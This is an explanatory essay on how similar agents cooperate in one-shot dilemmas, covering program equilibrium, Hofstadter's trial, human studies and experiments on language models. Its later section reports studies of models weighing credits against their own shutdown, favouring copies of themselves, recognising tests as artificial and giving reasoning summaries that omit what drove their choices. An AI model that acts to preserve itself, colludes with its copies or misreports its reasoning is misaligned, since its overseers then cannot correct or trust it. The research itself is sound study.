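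A trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, does worse than a cautious one, which defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues settled the open question of what happens when the two meet. In their proof system, exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since the cautious program never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects, so it gets 5 and the trusting program gets 0.

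In practice, it may also be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what the other program will do if it is a large neural network.

### Programs that simulate each other

It is easier to run a neural network than to prove something about it. But if two programs each simulated the other before moving, neither would ever finish. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move.

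Suppose two such programs meet and ε is 0.1. Row's program usually simulates Column's, which usually simulates Row's. Each program in the chain has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating immediately, so the chain ends after nine simulations on average. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies this move, and the copying continues back up the chain until Row itself cooperates. Column cooperates for the same reason.

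A designer who sends a defector against this program gets 5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.4. If the rival's program instead cooperates with probability x, the simulating program cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9x, and the rival's expected payoff is

1.4 + 2.5x − 0.9x².

The rival's average payoff rises with x and reaches 3 when x is 1, so the rival cannot gain by defecting even occasionally. If ε were above 1/3, it could gain by defecting occasionally. The program loses little against a defector, averaging 0.9 when it could have had 1 by defecting too.

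With three players, if each program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts 1.8 more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the sequence begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.05. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. Here there are two, so it acts as if two rounds had taken place. To find out what happened in them, it runs all the programs on shortened sequences, which start at 0.05 for the first round and at 0.4 for the second. In the first round there is no history to simulate, so the programs move immediately. Each program simulates only rounds earlier than its own, so the process ends.

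The history also shows who defected first. In one of their examples, two of the three players can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. The third player can do nothing or punish one of these two by transferring 3 from that player to the other. If the third player simulated only one of them and saw a defection, it could not tell whether that player had defected first or was responding to the other's defection. With the full history, the programs can punish the player who defected first, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium that gives each player 6.

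With shared random numbers, simulation-based programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, they cannot achieve all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Simulation makes cooperation less brittle, but designers still have to settle on one of many equilibria.

### Seeing only how different the agents are

Oesterheld and colleagues study agents that cannot read each other's code. Each designer submits a policy, and before acting, each agent sees a single number measuring how different the two policies are. In their main example, an agent that cooperates gives the other agent 3, and an agent that defects gives itself 1. Each agent therefore gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4.

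Each designer chooses a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the difference it sees is no higher than that threshold. This difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each agent and uniformly between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate.

If one designer lowers the threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, each agent sees a difference of 0.1 plus its own noise. The designer's own agent cooperates when its noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80 per cent of the time. The lower threshold also makes the two policies differ, and the rival's agent reacts to that difference by cooperating only 90 per cent of the time. The designer gains 0.2 from defecting but loses 0.3 from the rival's reduced cooperation, so the designer's payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

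Any threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium if both designers choose it. At 1/2, for example, each agent cooperates half the time and gets a payoff of 2. Both agents always defecting is also an equilibrium. The equilibria also depend on the type of noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and cooperation is worth 2 instead of 3 to the other agent, the agents cooperate at most half the time in every equilibrium.

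The main theorem covers all two-player games. Any joint move, randomised or not, that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs is an equilibrium outcome under some measure of difference. The measure needs only two values, such as 0 if the designers submit a particular pair of policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its part of the desired joint move when it receives 0, and punishes the other player when it receives 1. A single number can therefore support as much cooperation as full access to code, if someone supplies a suitable measure. But the measure in the proof may have little to do with likeness, since it can treat two different policies as alike and two copies of one policy as different.

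More natural measures narrow the range of outcomes. A second theorem covers symmetric games in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. It assumes that the measure treats the players symmetrically, that a policy never scores as more different from its own copy than from another policy, and, roughly, that very high values carry no information about what a policy does. Under these conditions, both designers get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates, because a designer who got less could gain by copying the rival's policy. The theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because defecting there gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

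### Can agents learn to use the signal?

A cooperative equilibrium is of little use to designers if their agents never reach it in training. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with neural networks in a more complex dilemma. Each network produced a mathematical function rather than choosing between two moves, and the payoffs depended on how close that function was to a "cooperate" function and a "defect" function. Each network scored −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The networks received a noisy measure of how much their outputs differed, and took turns training to do better against the other's current version.

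When the networks started from random settings, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of about −5.26 over 26 runs. Cooperating with similar agents raises a network's payoff only if the other agent already does the same, and a network is unlikely to arrive at this behaviour by chance.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against copies of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large. After the networks trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs were still partly cooperative, and the average payoff across all 28 runs was about −2.77. They had cooperated almost fully before this second stage, so self-interested training preserved only some of the cooperation. Random opponents are easy to tell from copies, so this preparation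 may not teach an agent to recognise a rival that has trained to exploit it.

### When a rival can imitate likeness

A defector can exploit a conditional cooperator by appearing to be one too. Duclaux and colleagues model this risk by giving each program only probabilities about which program it faces. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they might submit, they could substitute one that looks the same to the rival but makes any move they want. If both players can do this, the program equilibria in which designers do not randomise produce exactly the same outcomes as the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, however much else the programs reveal about themselves.

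Suppose two agents check how similar they are by comparing their answers to a hundred questions. A designer could build an agent that gives the same answers as a cooperative agent but defects in the game. The test deters this only if the designer's agent cannot tell the test questions from the real game.

The answer also depends on whether the designer's choice affects the measure of likeness. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for players with a fixed likeness score b, the probability that the other player would make the same change of strategy. Their definition gives the symmetric Nash equilibria when b is 0 and the best common strategy, as under common behaviour, when b is 1. In a dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, a player who switches to defection gains 1 and loses 2b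 on average, so mutual cooperation is stable if b is at least 1/2. But since the score is fixed, sending a defector does not lower it, and, as Kundu and colleagues acknowledge, a causal reasoner will still defect. In the threshold example, by contrast, even a causal reasoner has a reason to cooperate, because defecting more often makes the agents look less alike.

### Agents that infer their own likeness

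Agents may also work out how alike they are without a score. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, model agents that predict their own actions and the world around them. Such an agent starts out uncertain about how it makes its own decisions. It then treats its decision as evidence about what agents that may be like it will decide.

These agents initially give more weight to possible universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two copies of the same program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so the agents start out expecting some similarity between programs. They then revise their beliefs based on what they observe.

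Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. The proof requires that the agents' initial beliefs allow for the universe they are in. Identical agents can then cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without reading each other's code. In a later paper, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) use the same theory to explain cooperation between AI agents that plan ahead.

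A designer may still hesitate to send such an agent, because a rival could send one that behaves the same way until the decisive move and then defects. The theory explains why similar agents may cooperate once they exist, but a self-interested designer would also need some protection against imitators.

The approach in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) does not require the agents to be alike. The agents train against many kinds of co-player and learn to adapt during an encounter to whichever kind they face. They can cooperate this way over a series of moves, but not in a game where each player moves only once.

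### Binding deals

Rosenschein and Genesereth's binding deals protect a cooperative agent without requiring it to check how its rival decides. A designer gains nothing by sending an agent that accepts only the outcome where it exploits its rival, because the agents then reach no deal and both defect.

Such deals require an exchange of offers and an enforcer. Program equilibrium needs no enforcer once the programs are running, but the agents must be able to read each other's code, and the designers must be unable to change it afterwards.

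Likeness becomes relevant again when the agents could agree on more than one deal. Rosenschein and Genesereth discuss this game:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

The players are assumed to be "similar bargainers", meaning that both accept any outcome that gives them at least a shared minimum payoff. If both insist on 5, there is no deal. If both accept 3 or more, they agree on top and left and get 3 each. If both accept 2 or more, the arbiter may choose either 3 each or 2 each. Both should therefore set their minimum at 3. This applies the common-behaviour assumption to offers, because each player chooses how hard to bargain on the assumption that the other will bargain equally hard.

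Each player is then also tempted again to depart alone. In their version of chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 5. If Row expects Column to settle for as little as 2, Row does best by accepting only the outcome worth 5. If Column reasons the same way, they reach no agreement.

Rosenschein and Genesereth suggest letting each player offer several joint moves as a package, which the other must match exactly. In battle of the sexes, the package could be a 50% chance of each shared evening, worth 1.5 to each player on average. If one player left out the evening they liked less, the offers would not match and there would be no deal.

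## What do people and AI systems do when they face someone like themselves?

A person might cooperate with someone similar for at least three reasons. They may choose as if their own move determined the other player's, as under common behaviour. They may expect the other player to share their inclination to cooperate, and want to cooperate in return. Or they may care about what the other player gets. Few experiments can distinguish these reasons, and only the first matches the reasoning that Hofstadter and the Stanford group recommended. Expecting similarity does not by itself give a self-interested player a reason to cooperate, because a player who expects cooperation still earns more by defecting.

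### Hofstadter's trial and the Luring Lottery

In 1983 Hofstadter invited twenty friends to play a single prisoner's dilemma for money from *Scientific American*. Each gave one answer, "cooperate" or "defect", which counted as their move against each of the other nineteen. Each pairing paid the usual $5, $3, $1 or $0. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. His letter told the players not to consult anyone and to aim only to get as much money as possible for themselves.

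Fourteen people defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. A defector who had switched alone would have got only $18, so defecting was the better choice if the other players' choices were independent of their own. But each defector would have got $14 more if everybody had cooperated.

Hofstadter had hoped that most of his friends would find the superrational argument, but none of the cooperators he quotes used it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international magazine to list him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Sidney Nagel, who defected, lost sleep looking for a justification for cooperating but concluded that his choice would not affect anyone else's.

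Scott Buresh's answer is the most informative, because he did assume that the others thought as he did. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, so he predicted six or seven cooperators. He then calculated that defecting would pay him about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. His prediction was correct, but he used the similarity only to predict the others' choices.

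The trial had no comparison group of players who thought they were facing people unlike themselves. Its players also knew Hofstadter and expected him to write about them, which gave them reasons to cooperate apart from the payoffs. Hofstadter later wished he had stressed in the letter how rational all the players were. The result therefore shows that intelligent people do not readily come up with the superrational argument, but not what they would do if convinced that the others had accepted it.

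Hofstadter then announced a Luring Lottery, open to anyone. People could claim any number of entries on a single postcard, and the prize was $1 million divided by the total number claimed. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column closely. If each had rolled a 6,667-sided die and sent in a single entry only if it landed on one particular face, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000.

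More than 2,000 postcards arrived. People asked for one entry on 1,133 of them, which alone would have cut the prize to under $900. Another 33 people asked for a million entries, and 14 asked for a googolplex, a number with more zeros than there are atoms in the visible universe. Dozens of readers competed to define the largest number they could, and the prize shrank to almost nothing.

The lottery is weaker evidence than the trial. One enormous entry reduces the prize to almost nothing, however carefully everybody else reasons. A few readers wrote that they had rolled a die and stayed out, but Hofstadter had no way to count the others who did the same. A reader who sent in a googolplex gave up only a tiny chance of winning, and may have enjoyed the contest more.

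### When the other player's move is unknown

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported that many people cooperated when they did not know the other player's move, but defected when they knew it, whether the other player had cooperated or defected.

These people violated the sure-thing principle, the statistician Leonard Savage's name for the assumption that if a move is right whatever the other player does, it is also right when the other player's move is unknown. Binmore's argument about payoffs requires this further assumption.

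A steady concern for the other player cannot explain this pattern. Suppose Row values their own payoff plus w times the other player's. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Row then cooperates with a known cooperator if w is above 2/3 and with a known defector if w is above 1/4. Someone who defects in both cases has a w of at most 1/4, so they should also defect when they don't know the other's move. Expecting the other player to cooperate doesn't explain the pattern either, since these people defected even when they knew the other had cooperated.

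The pattern fits people who choose as if their own move settled the other player's, because they can no longer think this way once they know what the other has done. Shafir and Tversky offered another explanation, that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), they suggest that someone may have one reason for a choice if an event occurs and a different reason for it if the event does not, and so have no clear reason while the outcome is unknown. In the dilemma, a player might defect against a cooperator to earn more and against a defector for protection. Without either reason in mind, the player may notice mainly that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. Shafir and Tversky interpreted choices in Newcomb's problem in the same way.

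An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how alike the players are. If people merely fail to think through the cases, they should fail just as often with a partner who is nothing like them.

### Expecting others to choose alike

In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a board that said "REPENT". As Dhami and al-Nowaihi recount, those who agreed expected 63.5 per cent of their peers to agree, while those who refused expected 23.3 per cent to do so. Psychologists call this tendency to expect others to choose as we do social projection. According to a 2007 review by Joachim Krueger, it is automatic, because occupying people with another mental task does not weaken it and suppressing it takes considerable effort.

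People project their own states onto others even when there is no choice to influence. In a 2005 experiment by Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein, participants who were hungry or thirsty tended to think that a hiker lost in the woods would feel the same way. Projection alone therefore does not show that people think their own state or choice determines anyone else's.

In the dilemma, too, cooperators mostly expect cooperation and defectors mostly expect defection. But these expectations come from different people, whereas an evidential reasoner needs to estimate what the other player will do given each of their own two moves. Cooperators' answers don't show what they would have expected if they had defected. Some people may also start out expecting cooperation, and then cooperate because they don't want to exploit the other player.

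Two studies that Dhami and al-Nowaihi cite varied the partner. Melissa Acevedo and Krueger found in 2005 that people inferred another human's choice from their own, but did not do this with a nonhuman partner. This suggests that perceived likeness matters, although people may also care less about what a nonhuman partner gets. In 2005, Simon Gächter and Christian Thöni had people play one round of a public-goods game, in which each player decides how much to give to a fund that benefits everyone, and then grouped the players by how much they gave. Over the next ten rounds, the groups of high contributors came close to giving the maximum. But this sorting puts generous people together, and they may have just stayed generous or repaid one another.

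People also cooperate without any cue that the other player is like them. Dhami and al-Nowaihi put the usual cooperation rate in one-shot dilemmas at about 50 per cent when the moves have neutral labels, and at up to 60 per cent when the experimenter calls the game something friendlier, such as "cooperative game". They think a friendlier name makes people treat their own wish to cooperate as stronger evidence about others. The name could equally remind people how they are supposed to behave.

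### Real twins

Philosophers often describe the prisoner's dilemma between similar players as a dilemma between twins. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged from about 11 to 83, play it over a series of rounds. They found that identical twins cooperated more often and more continuously than fraternal twins.

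Fraternal twins are a good comparison group because they are also the same age and usually grow up together. But identical twins may be closer to each other, and Segal and Hershberger examined social closeness and similarity in IQ as possible reasons for the difference in cooperation. Repeated rounds also let twins reward and punish each other, so the design cannot rule out any of the three explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that twins cooperate more than strangers do, but that there is no suggestion that they reach cooperation through the argument from likeness.

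### Telling language models how alike they are

Language models can face an actual copy of themselves, and it is easy to change one sentence in their instructions without changing anything else. Kundu and colleagues used this to test nine models in a single dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, meaning how similarly the two "reason and come to conclusions when facing the same strategic problem". The prompt added that both agents were independently maximising their own points and that both saw this information. They ran each model ten times at each level of similarity.

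When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. With a score, they split as follows:

| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5** | Always defect at 0%, always cooperate from somewhere between 60% and 80% upwards |
| **GPT 5.4 mini** | Defects at every level |
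| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperates in 70% of runs at a score of 80%, never at 100% |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixes both moves at every level, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

With these payoffs, a player who treats the score as the chance that the other player would switch moves with them should cooperate when the score is above 50 per cent. Gemini's cooperation rose sharply at about that score when the researchers let it reason at length. When the researchers raised the gains from cooperation, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time at scores of just 10 to 30 per cent, as the same calculation predicts.

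If the models had cooperated out of a general concern for others, they would also have cooperated without the score. Their written reasoning is further evidence against this explanation. Another model searched this reasoning for seventeen kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important throughout, while maximising the total payoff was mostly absent. Appeals to superrationality became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96 per cent of responses.

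The same degree of similarity could also lead to defection. At 60 per cent similarity, Gemma cooperated in one run because it assumed a 60 per cent chance that the other player would reach the same conclusion. In another run it defected, arguing that a similar agent would also see that defection is dominant. Claude Haiku and GPT 5.4 mini gave this second argument even at 100 per cent similarity. Dekel and Gul likewise hold that the players will make the same choice because both will defect.

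These experiments come closest to showing players who choose as if their move determined the other player's, but much of this effect came from the prompt, which described the link between the two agents' reasoning. Small changes in wording had large effects. When the researchers gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Claude Haiku always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

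The models were also poor at judging whether a score was relevant. In one condition, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude Haiku still cooperated when it was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, but sometimes cooperated when it was 100 per cent.

The models did not always apply the 50 per cent rule even where it held. In a public-goods game with three players, each point given returned half a point to everybody, so giving made sense if each of the other two was more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Only Gemini gave at high rates when the score was 60 per cent or above. DeepSeek and Gemma gave points in at most 42 per cent of runs at any score, and Claude Haiku never gave at all. In chicken, Gemma always went straight at a score of 0 per cent. One rationale is that a completely different player will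 swerve, but two players who reason this way crash.

Kundu and colleagues also had models play one another with similarity scores based on their answers to test questions. On a very hard exam, different models' answers matched so rarely that the models almost always defected, averaging 1.02 points. When each model instead read the other's answers and reasoning and judged their similarity itself, the average on the same exam rose to 1.62. The models rated themselves as much more similar than their answers were.

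### Telling models that they face themselves

Shared reasoning may matter more for cooperation than shared identity. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether the models expected shared reasoning, not on whether the other player was the same model.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) changed what models were told about their opponent, but not the opponent itself. Two models played twenty rounds of a public-goods game. Each received 10 points a round and could put any number of them into a pool, which then grew by 60 per cent and was split equally. The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. The second description was false, since GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing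 Qwen3. Some prompts also told the models to put collective welfare or their own payoff first. The researchers ran 100 games for every combination.

A second experiment reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name each round and no longer asked for reasons. The table shows how many more points a model gave per round, on average, when it believed that it was playing itself. The first number in each cell comes from the original experiment and the second from the reworded one:

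| | Both told to put collective welfare first | Both given only the rules | Both told to put their own payoff first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2.3, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.3 | 3.0, 0.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.4, −0.3 | 0.5, 0.2 | 3.3, 0.5 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | −1.1, 0.4 | 0.2, −0.2 | 2.0, −0.5 |
| **Qwen3** | −2.8, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.4 | 2.6, −0.6 |

In the original experiment, selfish models gave more to a supposed copy. A player who assumes common behaviour would do the same, because if both players give everything, each gets 16 points a round instead of 10. But models with the collective instruction gave less to a supposed copy, and with no instruction the name made little difference. Most of the effect disappeared with the new wording, and it reversed for two of the selfish models.

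Long and Teplica then had four real copies of each model play together for 50 games per condition. With the collective instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told that the other players were copies of it, the opposite of its earlier response. With the selfish instruction, there was no significant difference. Across all four models, five of the twelve comparisons were not statistically significant.

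The models seldom mentioned playing themselves when they gave reasons, although some noted that both players had similar reasoning abilities. Since the game was repeated, they could also have been trying to encourage future contributions. The design shows that a name can change behaviour, but not why.

A high rate of cooperation between copies is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of one-shot public-goods games with no cue that the other players were like it. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced its rate of cooperation by 57.7 per cent.

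### Do models care about their copies?

The question matters in practice because copies of the same AI model already work together. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) discusses incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated during training, often in ways that reduced an individual copy's chance of success. The copies might have valued the group's success for its own sake, wanted the same result or found one another easy to predict. Perrault and Wilder argue that the public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

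One study tested GPT Sol 5.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in an imaginary environment where each model instance earned credits and paid 10 credits per round to keep running. An instance would shut down permanently if its balance fell below zero. One instance chose how to divide credits or tasks between itself and another. The other made no choice and, in the basic version, never learned of the decision, so the first instance could not expect cooperation from it and had no favour to repay.

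GPT Sol valued credits for its "continuation", a duplicate with the same conversation history, as highly as its own. It was often willing to shut down to give the continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a "fork". The prompt described the two in identical words apart from the name, so this difference cannot come from how alike the instances were. Perrault and Wilder interpret it as concern for whatever the model treats as close to itself. Claude Fable valued credits for nearly every other model as highly as its own, so it would have cooperated with a copy even if likeness did not matter to it.

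In another condition, the prompt said that the test would run many times and that success meant a high average number of credits for the model. Under this measure, a model that gives to its copies benefits when a copy chooses, much as Ginsberg's agents benefit from a procedure that treats them well in both positions. Only Claude Fable gave its copies' credits more weight than other models' credits. GPT Sol and GLM became more selfish, even towards copies. Perrault and Wilder therefore found no sign that being able to predict what copies would do led these two models to cooperate with them.

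The models' stated reasons were not always a reliable guide to these choices. GLM usually mentioned reputation when the possibility of a good reputation changed its behaviour, but the summaries of GPT Sol's reasoning often left out factors that had clearly affected its choices. Some models also recognised the scenario as artificial, and GLM said so in 19 per cent of its responses in the basic version. Perrault and Wilder warn that such results may not carry over to other settings, because changing the framing can dramatically alter these models' behaviour.

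### Could the models have learned the answer?

Language models have probably read about Newcomb's problem, superrationality and the prisoner's dilemma between twins, so their answers may repeat arguments from their training. Kundu and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Caspar Oesterheld and others tested models on Newcomb-like questions and found that more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more. Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. More capable models may reason better about such problems, but they may also remember more of what philosophers have written about them.

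Most models in the similarity experiments changed their moves when the payoffs or the score changed, so they were not just repeating a fixed answer. Some worked out the 50 per cent threshold from the payoffs. But they could have learned both that calculation and the standard argument for defecting in training. To rule this out, researchers would need to test models trained without discussions of either, which none of these experiments did.
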